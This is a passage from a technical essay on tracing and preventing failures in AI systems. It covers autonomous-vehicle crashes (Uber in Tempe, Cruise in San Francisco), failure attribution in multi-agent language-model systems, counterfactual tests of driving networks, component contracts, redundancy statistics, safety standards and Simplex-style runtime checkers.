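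The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system and had people rate the new captions. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850.

| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
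| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities, such as "holding" or "riding", made the system slightly worse. The drop was seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, but the effect is clearer in individual cases. The detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed that word, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a component can make the system's output worse.

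The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but in the experiment, improving the reranker did. The method probably explains part of this. The reranker comes last, so a person who corrects its output chooses the final caption and can avoid the other components' mistakes, if one of the ten captions offered is good. For 19.2% of the photographs, most people found no good caption among the ten. The table is therefore a better guide to where a repair would help than to which component made the mistakes. It also shows the effect of a perfect repair, which engineers may not be able to make.

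### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The main official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

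The sensors detected the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the agency's early findings that radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) registered her about 6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, so she was then about 115 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in less than 30 metres.

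The software then gave her a series of different labels, and according to the NTSB, each change reset her tracking history. A tracker works out an object's speed and direction from its successive positions. After a reset, the system can predict only from the latest position, so a person who has been crossing the road for several seconds looks like an object that has just appeared and may not be moving.

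About 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had coded a delay that kept it from braking at once. Uber initially said that it had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed the car to about 10 miles per hour by the time it reached the pedestrian, ignoring any lag in the brakes. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking might also have helped, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they were off while Uber's software was in control.

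Blame by replacement identifies several causes here. If the software had classified the pedestrian consistently, it would have kept her tracking history and probably braked earlier. Without the delay before braking, the car would have hit her more slowly, if at all. An attentive operator could also have braked. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor.

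The separate components let investigators establish that the sensors had worked and that the failures were in tracking and in the decision to brake. With a single network, they would have had the sensor data and a late braking command, but much less evidence of how one led to the other. However, the explicit design also caused part of the problem, because a change of label could erase an object's tracking history, which can't happen in a system without fixed labels. The interfaces made it possible for Uber's engineers to find both faults beforehand, by reading the code or by testing the car with somebody walking a bicycle across the road, but did not ensure that anyone made these checks.

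### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact. Exponent also concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman then fell out of the lidar's view, the left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. The software had classified the frontal impact as a side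 collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's position. Investigators could identify each error because the software stored these facts as separate values.

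Pulling over was reasonable for the situation the software had recorded, since a car should usually clear the lane after a minor side collision. The system had tracked a pedestrian directly ahead moments earlier, but that information evidently did not keep the car from moving. To prevent this, the designers would have needed an interface to notify the component in charge of pulling over that a pedestrian had just disappeared near the car. Separate components do not send such a message unless a designer anticipates the need for it.

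To find out which of the three errors was decisive, engineers would have to correct each one and rerun the crash. Outsiders cannot do this, and a detailed log does not help them if they cannot see it. Koopman (2024), who studied the crash using the reports that Cruise commissioned, notes that the public version of Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted. Regulators had trouble getting even the basic facts. According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits partly because the regulator said the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

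### When the components are language models

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own role. One may plan, another search the web and a third write code. They pass each other messages in ordinary language, so every interface is readable, but finding the agent that made a mistake is still hard.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem by replacement. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with a correct action by agent i at step t and suitably adjusted steps afterwards. The agent's action was a decisive error if

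Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Who&When is a test set of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts read the logs, without rerunning the failures, and judged which step was decisive in each. This took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps.

The paper's headline result combines figures from two methods as if they came from a single best one: 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step. Given the whole log at once, GPT-4o reached 53.5% for agents but only 8.7% for steps. When it went through the log step by step, it reached 14.2% for steps but only 32.1% for agents. Random guessing would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. In half of the tests behind these averages, GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to the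 original task.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of why it is hard to find the agent that failed. A program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake ended up in the final answer. Several messages in the log are wrong, but only one agent introduced the error. BLADE estimates which earlier messages each agent relied on, then checks whether the agent used them correctly, passed on an existing error or added a new one.

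In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model draws a graph of what each part of the run took from earlier parts. It then works backwards from the failure, checking the log as it goes. The table compares Who&When results obtained without giving the model the correct answer. Software assembled the "generated" systems for each task, while people designed the "hand-crafted" one, Magentic-One.

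| Method | Generated: agent | Generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Whole log, Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

Results have improved a lot since 2025, mainly because the models got better. On the generated systems, replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Opus 5 added 33 points to step accuracy, and the graph added another 9. The hand-crafted system is still difficult. Its logs have up to 130 steps, and even the best method in the table misses the labelled step in more than two thirds of cases.

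Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on Who&When Pro, a newer collection. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's creators made 12,326 failures by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where the run then failed, so the correct label is known. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of these artificial failures of Magentic-One, compared with 31.0% of the same system's natural failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the task "nearly saturated" for runs with a single agent and leaves them out. An inserted error is probably easier to spot because the rest of the run was sound, whereas an agent that fails by itself may make several mistakes. The natural failures may also come from longer runs.

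### Labels that a simple rule can guess

High scores on failure-finding tests can come from patterns in the test data rather than an understanding of the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, beating every trained method in the comparison. Many of these agents had failed by leaving something out, and the labels marked the step where the agent gave up as the faulty one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar flaw in another test set, where the last step with any written reasoning was the faulty one 99.7% of the time.

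When an agent gives up, which step counts as decisive depends on the definition. In one set of runs, a language model picked the labelled step only 41% of the time, and it often named an earlier cause instead. Its accuracy rose to 85% when the researchers told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point of giving up. Many of its misses had therefore come from a different definition of "decisive" rather than from misreading the logs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, and its test set accepts more than one.

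### Rerunning an agent from the suspected step

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by replacing the action. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. A second model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one new action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times.

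Language models behave a little differently on every run, so an agent may succeed the second time without any help. The researchers therefore also restart the agent five times from the same point with its original action, as a placebo. The score is

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent's email to a customer was missing something. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a corrected email at step 43. With that correction, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none with the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five attempts with its original action.

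The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on the 62 failures. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

A repair can succeed without fixing the root cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. An operator could rescue the run by making the agent either read the policy or pay the right amount, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5.

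The agents in this experiment were single language models, so replay does not require a modular pipeline. Replay works because each call to an outside tool passes through a readable interface, and because the simulated shop can return exactly to an earlier state. It identifies the bad action but not what inside the model produced it.

### Shortcuts inside a single network

Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could combine to cause it. Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, note that an end-to-end model would typically appear in the tree as one node. They propose adding nodes for the kinds of error it can make, such as imagining an obstacle or misjudging how another car will move. This helps designers decide what to guard against, but after a crash, investigators still have to find out which error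 occurred.

Shortcut learning is a common kind of error that does not show up in ordinary test scores. The network relies on something that accompanied the right answer in its training data but was not the reason for it. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network that learns by imitating people responds to something that accompanied a person's action rather than to what caused it.

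The standard example is a camera that can see a brake light on the dashboard. In recordings, the light is on almost whenever the driver is braking, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose that in one minute of video at 10 frames per second, the driver brakes once for three seconds and the light follows one frame late. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it ends, so it is right in 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the car never starts braking.

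In a pipeline, engineers can check whether the list of objects sent to the planner included the pedestrian. With a single network, they can change the input and see whether the output changes.

### Deleting pedestrians from real images

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether six published driving systems, including version 1.5 of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, take account of pedestrians. The main test used 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and proceeded as follows.

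1. They gave the system the original image and recorded its plan for the next 2.5 seconds.
2. They cut the pedestrian out, filled the gap with background and recorded the new plan. A separate detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images and 8.5% of the edited ones.
3. They darkened the original image to look like night, which should not change the correct plan, and recorded a third plan.
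4. They compared the plans with the path that the pedestrian really took.

A response counted as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres on average and added at least 0.5 metres of clearance. The first condition is easy to meet, since steady braking of about 0.5 metres per second squared is enough. Where a darkened image was available, seeing the pedestrian also had to move the plan further than darkening the image did.

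In most of the recordings the car was standing still, so an unchanged plan was usually correct. The researchers therefore repeated the test, telling each system that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, which gave 4,428 combinations of scene, speed and system. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would have been. Seeing the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in 15 of those (1.9%). For each system, the median gain in clearance was 3 centimetres or less.

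When plans did change, they often changed in the wrong direction. At the recorded speeds, seeing the pedestrian changed the plan noticeably in 121 cases. Clearance increased by at least half a metre in 43 of these and decreased by at least that much in 42. On a second set of scenes, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did.

Yang and colleagues also found systems that were safe for the wrong reason. DiffusionDrive rarely reached a pedestrian because it planned to drive only half as far as a human would. AutoVLA planned about the same distance as a human. At 8 metres per second, its plan reached the pedestrian's position in 32.1% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and in 29.8% when the pedestrian was gone.

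These tests were open-loop, so the 1.9% figure is not the share of pedestrians that the cars would avoid on the road. A real car makes a new plan many times a second. At 8 metres per second, it needs about 5 metres to stop under hard braking, so if one plan fails to account for a pedestrian 15 metres away, the car may still brake in time by following a later plan. A closed-loop test could show whether it does.

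The changed speeds are another weakness. Some of the systems also use earlier frames, which in most scenes showed the car standing still while the speed input put it at 8 metres per second. These systems might respond better if the inputs agreed. SimLingo, one of the six, had learned to drive only in simulation, and it had the most plans that moved towards the pedestrian. The editing itself caused a smaller problem, since pasting similar patches onto empty road produced 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

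Even with these reservations, the result is worrying. A system can ignore a pedestrian safely if it is already slowing for another reason, such as a crossing or a car ahead. That cannot explain the 787 cases, because in all of them the plan without the pedestrian came too close.

### What edited inputs can locate

Editing the input can show whether a particular object in the scene affected the plan. Researchers test a chatbot's faithfulness the same way when they change a date in a retrieved document. The test needs no access to the network's weights, and a few dozen images can support a broad result. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 images are enough to show that lighting affects a system's plans more than a pedestrian does. Showing that a system responds to danger at all can take hundreds of images.

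The edit cannot show where in the network the failure arose. If deleting a pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged, the network may have missed the pedestrian, detected the pedestrian but wrongly forecast that they would stay on the pavement, or forecast their path correctly but given it too little weight. These faults need different repairs, such as more images of pedestrians, more recordings of people crossing, or a training objective that penalizes close passes more heavily.

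Engineers can narrow down what failed if the network also produces a list of objects. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the cause is probably poor detection. But the plan can draw on information that never reached the list, as in UniAD. Engineers can also copy internal activity from one run into another, as van Dort and Heuss did with citations. This identifies the layers that matter, but nobody assigned those layers a task, so it may remain unclear what they got wrong.

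An edit also tests only the cause that somebody thought of. If a car braked because of a reflection in a puddle, it would still brake after engineers deleted the pedestrians, the other cars and the traffic lights one at a time. Engineers can eventually try replacing every component in a pipeline, but a camera image can be edited in more ways than anyone could test.

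## Whether guarantees for the parts make the whole safe

Regulators want evidence that a car is safe before it carries passengers. Developers can test the whole system, or they can establish properties of each component and use them to infer whether the whole system is safe. The second approach requires components with known inputs and outputs. Modular pipelines have such components, which is one of the main safety arguments for using them.

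### A contract for each component

A contract consists of an assumption A about what a component receives and a guarantee G about what it then does. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does (A ⇒ G). If A is false, the component can do anything and still satisfy the contract.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a person standing in the road, and its components have these invented contracts:

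- **Detector:** if the person is within 50 metres and nothing blocks the camera's view, the detector reports them, with a distance that is right to within 1 metre.
- **Planner:** if the reported distance is right to within 1 metre, the planner orders full braking before the person is less than 19 metres away.
- **Brakes:** if the road is dry and the planner orders full braking, the car starts to slow within half a second, at 5 metres per second squared or more.

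The car covers at most 5 metres before it starts to slow and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while it brakes, so it stops at least 4 metres short of the person. This conclusion follows only if every component satisfies its contract, each guarantee establishes what the next component assumes, and the remaining assumptions, such as a dry road, are true.

Contracts can expose hidden dependencies. The planner described earlier, which had learned to rely on a detector that reported every distance 10% short, would fail a contract like this one because it brakes in time only when the reported distances are too short. Contracts are much harder to write for UniAD's learned vectors, which have no known correct value. A single network can have only one contract, from camera images to final command.

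Learned components satisfy their contracts only most of the time. If three components do so with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃)

With 99% for each, this gives at least 97%, however the failures are related.

Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines contracts in this way and tried it on a simulated emergency braking system. The car measured the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and used the median of the three. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that a filter in the control system always orders full braking when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the brakes work as expected in at least 99% of cases, and that the makers of the radar and laser guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions,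 such as clear air for the laser. When both sensors are accurate, the median is too, whatever distance the camera system measures. This covered 35% of the situations, so only the other 65% needed testing in simulation.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without the sensor guarantees, the lower bound after the same testing time was 91.55%. The gap stayed at about three percentage points from the second hour to the eighth, so it may partly reflect assumptions about the sensors as well as saved testing time. If developers retrain the camera system, they have to repeat the perception tests, but the proof about the braking filter still holds.

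The sensors in this example were simple models that added errors to the true distance, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and real roads to later work. The result still allows a failure in about one in 18 cases.

### No complete specification of a pedestrian

The perception contract in that example covered only the distance to a vehicle that was always there. A pedestrian detector's contract has to start with "if there is a pedestrian", and nobody has a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian in an image. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume and somebody whose feet show beneath a parked van, but exclude a life-size poster. Designers can list such cases in words, but the detector receives pixel values, and engineers train a network largely because nobody can write down which pixel values show a pedestrian.

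Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that vision networks typically learn from labelled data without any formal or informal requirements. In practice, the labels serve as the specification. Tests can show that a detector agrees with the labels on similar images, but not that the labels cover everything a car must avoid.

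*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where safety engineers discussed this "semantic gap" between an engineer's understanding of a task and the features a network uses. They thought repeated rounds of testing the system and refining its requirements might be the only way to close the gap for many complex systems. They knew of successful formal proofs about planning and decision-making components, but thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely to become feasible.

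One way to avoid defining every object is to judge perception by its effect on driving. Mobileye's paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) does this for the comfort of the ride and treats dangerous errors separately. Let s be the true scene, ŝ the scene that perception reports, π(s) the action that the planner picks in scene s, and Q(s, a) a score for action a in that scene. Perception is accurate enough if

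Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

This means acting on the reported scene is at most ε worse than acting on the true one. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road would hardly count as an error. But testers still need to know the true scene s, so somebody has to decide what it includes.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

A test of the whole car doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, because every death counts, however the software classified the victim. Such a test is difficult because of the distance the cars must drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The human rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

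If a car is exactly that dangerous, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that such a car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A large commercial fleet can now drive 275 million miles, though strictly, only miles driven with the same software should be counted.

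The calculation also assumes that nobody knew anything about the car beforehand. A December 2025 post in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose engineers initially think there is an 80% chance that a car has half the human fatality rate and a 20% chance that it has double. By Bayes' rule, about 95 million miles without a death would make them 95% sure of the lower rate. This saves nearly two thirds of the driving, but only if the 80% was justified. Much of the evidence for that figure would have to come from tests of the components.

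### Two channels and what they share

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed by much more. Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each can detect a hazard by itself and has a probability of p = 10⁻⁴ of missing a critical object in any given hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with probability p² = 10⁻⁸. Testing that figure directly with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without a joint failure, while testing one channel takes only about 30,000 hours without a failure.

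Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both channels. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 500 times higher than if the channels failed independently. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from common causes, such as very heavy rain, a shared power supply or a type of hazard missing from both channels' training data.

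Mobileye divides its perception system into these two channels and argues that this makes them more independent, in the sense that the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, whereas a system that combined the sensors before building its model of the surroundings would need hundreds of millions of hours for each software update.

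*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets a target of 10⁷ hours between critical sensing failures and argues that two independent channels can reach it with 10⁴ hours each. Multiplying gives 10⁸ hours, but by the formula above, the system misses the target if more than about one failure in 1,100 has a common cause.

In an earlier version of the argument, two channels that each fail once in 30,000 hours give a system that fails about once in a billion hours. An article carried by MacSurfer questions whether the channels fail independently. If 5% of their failures have a common cause, the system fails about once in 600,000 hours. Mobileye can reply that cameras and radar rely on different physics, and that exact independence isn't necessary, since the theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described earlier allows one failure to make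 another up to c times as likely. But a 5% common-cause share in the two-channel example corresponds to a c of about 500, far above the 1.1 used earlier to illustrate the theory.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, measured how far neural networks share their errors. For two networks with the same small error rate p and a correlation of ρ between their errors,

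P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

When pairs of small networks were trained to recognise handwritten letters, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 if both learned from the same images and about 0.58 if they learned from separate ones. With separate images, each network was wrong on about 10% of test images. The correlation implies that both were wrong on about 6.5%, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the networks less accurate. In another test, networks looked at three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a rough substitute for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the savings that independent errors would allow.

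Handwritten letters are a long way from traffic, and these networks had far higher error rates than a car could tolerate, so the correlations themselves may not carry over to driving. The statistical result is more general. To get the full benefit of redundancy, ρ has to be about as small as p. With n hours of test data, an estimate of ρ has a random error of about 1/√n, so showing that it is below 10⁻⁴ takes roughly

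(1.96 / 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 380 million hours

This is slightly more than the 300 million hours needed to test the joint failure rate directly. Developers can avoid that much testing only if they have another reason to believe the sensors fail independently, such as knowledge of how they work.

The redundancy argument supports using separate channels, not separate stages. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a single network that combines all the sensors at the start can't benefit from redundancy, but two complete end-to-end networks with different sensors could. However, if the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, it reacts to the false alarms of both, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous.

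### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system, because accidents often arise from interactions among parts that each work as specified. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in its legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such a signal, and the software met its written requirements.

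A contract might have caught this error, because the software assumed that a signal from the legs meant a landing, and the sensors' guarantee did not support that assumption. So Leveson's objection is stronger against multiplying failure rates than against a full set of contracts. But contracts only cover interactions that somebody thought to describe. In the braking example, the car could stop 4 metres short of the pedestrian, as guaranteed, and still be hit from behind by a lorry following too closely. Engineers could add a requirement about following traffic only after they had noticed the problem.

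Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the accidents that designers want to prevent. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. An analyst can also do this for a car driven by a single network, because the commands to the brakes and steering remain visible. Combining the components into one network removes the interfaces between them, but the car still interacts with its passengers, its remote operators and other traffic.

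The seminar participants called a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A developer can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians, but the danger of those misses depends on the car's speed, its planner and the roads where it drives.

### What standards and UN rules require

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Developers assign each hazard a risk level, from A to D, that determines how rigorous their work must be. They may split a requirement at the strictest level between two components that each meet a lower level, if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. The standard also recommends software components of limited size with simple interfaces, which suits a pipeline of hand-written code better than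 a large neural network.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a person in an unusual position. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk from known and unknown scenarios. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that the standard gives no guidance on how safe a system must be.

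ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. According to Pitale and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, it requires safety analysis in every phase of development and emphasises data quality, robustness and explainability. They say none of these standards specifically addresses foundation models, the large pretrained networks at the core of many end-to-end systems.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping. Manufacturers must document the system and their safety analysis, pass an audit and tests, and fit a device that records when the system is in control. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

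These standards and UN rules allow both modular pipelines and single networks. They indirectly favour modularity because developers have to trace hazards to their causes and justify the measures against them, which is easier when the components have separate tasks. A developer of an end-to-end system can still comply by other means, such as more testing or a runtime checker.

### Scoring the failures of an end-to-end system

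HySAFE-AI, the method that Pitale and colleagues proposed in 2025, adapts two established techniques to end-to-end systems. One is the fault tree, to which they add kinds of network error, as described earlier. The other is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each element can fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. The scores cover how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Their product is the risk priority number:

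RPN = S × O × D

Traditional lists of failures use terms such as "missing value" or "incorrect value". HySAFE-AI connects these terms to neural network errors. For example, an "incorrect value" may be a hallucinated pedestrian. Pitale and colleagues applied the method to a design built from two published driving models and proposed a countermeasure for each failure.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection, before → after | RPN, before → after |
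|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary obstacle caused by low-precision arithmetic | 9 | 7 | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| Wrong forecast of other road users' movement in bad weather | 9 | 7 | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| Training data without new road users such as e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4 → 1 | 216 → 54 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |

The list can help designers notice failures they would otherwise overlook, but the reduced scores are not evidence that the system became safer, because they come from expert judgement and no experiment measured how well the countermeasures work. All eight failures in the full analysis end with a detection score of 1, the best possible. That score is optimistic for out-of-date training data, since a system that has never seen a new kind of vehicle may not detect that anything is missing.

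With the added checks, the fault tree shows that two or more things have to go wrong where one was enough before. The common-cause problem applies here too, because a learned monitor may fail in the same unusual conditions as the network it checks. To use HySAFE-AI, analysts also need access to the network's internal structure and must first identify components inside the end-to-end system, such as its encoder and trajectory planner.

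Formal guarantees for end-to-end driving are still rare. A 2026 survey by Guan and colleagues found that most public papers report empirical improvements, such as better benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. They also warn that the public literature may underrepresent safety work inside companies, including large-scale simulation and fleet monitoring. Modular systems with learned perception also lack formal guarantees for the perception component, which is their most important one. In the ScenicProver example, Lean could prove that the car brakes when the measured distance is too short, but the evidence that the measurement was right came from simulations and assumptions about the sensors.

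## Independent checkers around a learned core

Even when engineers cannot prove that a learned component is correct, they may be able to prove that its mistakes can do only limited harm. The learned core proposes an action, and a simpler, trusted component accepts, corrects or replaces it. Such a runtime checker works with either a single network or a modular pipeline.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, and a small checker then reads through the list to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always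 in order, even if the fast program is replaced by a person moving items around at random. Sha also describes a hospital pump with a button that gives the patient more morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

### Simplex

A program can check whether a list is sorted, but it often cannot tell whether a steering command is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in a 2001 article, uses a weaker test. The checker predicts what state the system will be in after the command, then determines whether a simple, trusted backup controller could still keep it safe from there.

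Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe, x the current state, u the command that the core proposes, and F(x, u) the state that would follow. The rule is

carry out u if F(x, u) ∈ R; otherwise use the backup

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, the backup is full braking at 5 metres per second squared, and the checker decides every half second. The car needs 10 metres to stop. When the obstacle is 16 metres away, the core proposes to keep going. This would leave 11 metres at the next decision, so the checker accepts. Half a second later, the same proposal would leave only 6 metres, so the checker rejects it, and the car brakes, stopping 1 metre short of the obstacle.

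Simplex guarantees that a system starting in R never leaves it, whatever the core proposes, because the checker accepts only commands that lead to a state in R, and the backup keeps the system there. The guarantee depends on correct measurements of x and a correct model F. Sha lists three further conditions: faults in the core must not corrupt the checker or the backup, the backup must run on time, and the backup must work despite every fault the designers allowed for. Physical damage can also make R wrong. If worn brakes decelerate the car in the example at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

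According to Sha, the Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Its normal flight controller is complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

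A reliable backup is harder to find for a car. Stopping is dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, so the system will try some bad actions during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2017 paper that appeared at a conference in 2018, adds a component called a shield that keeps the learner from breaking a fixed rule. Developers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation that describes sequences of events with terms such as "always" and "until". An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

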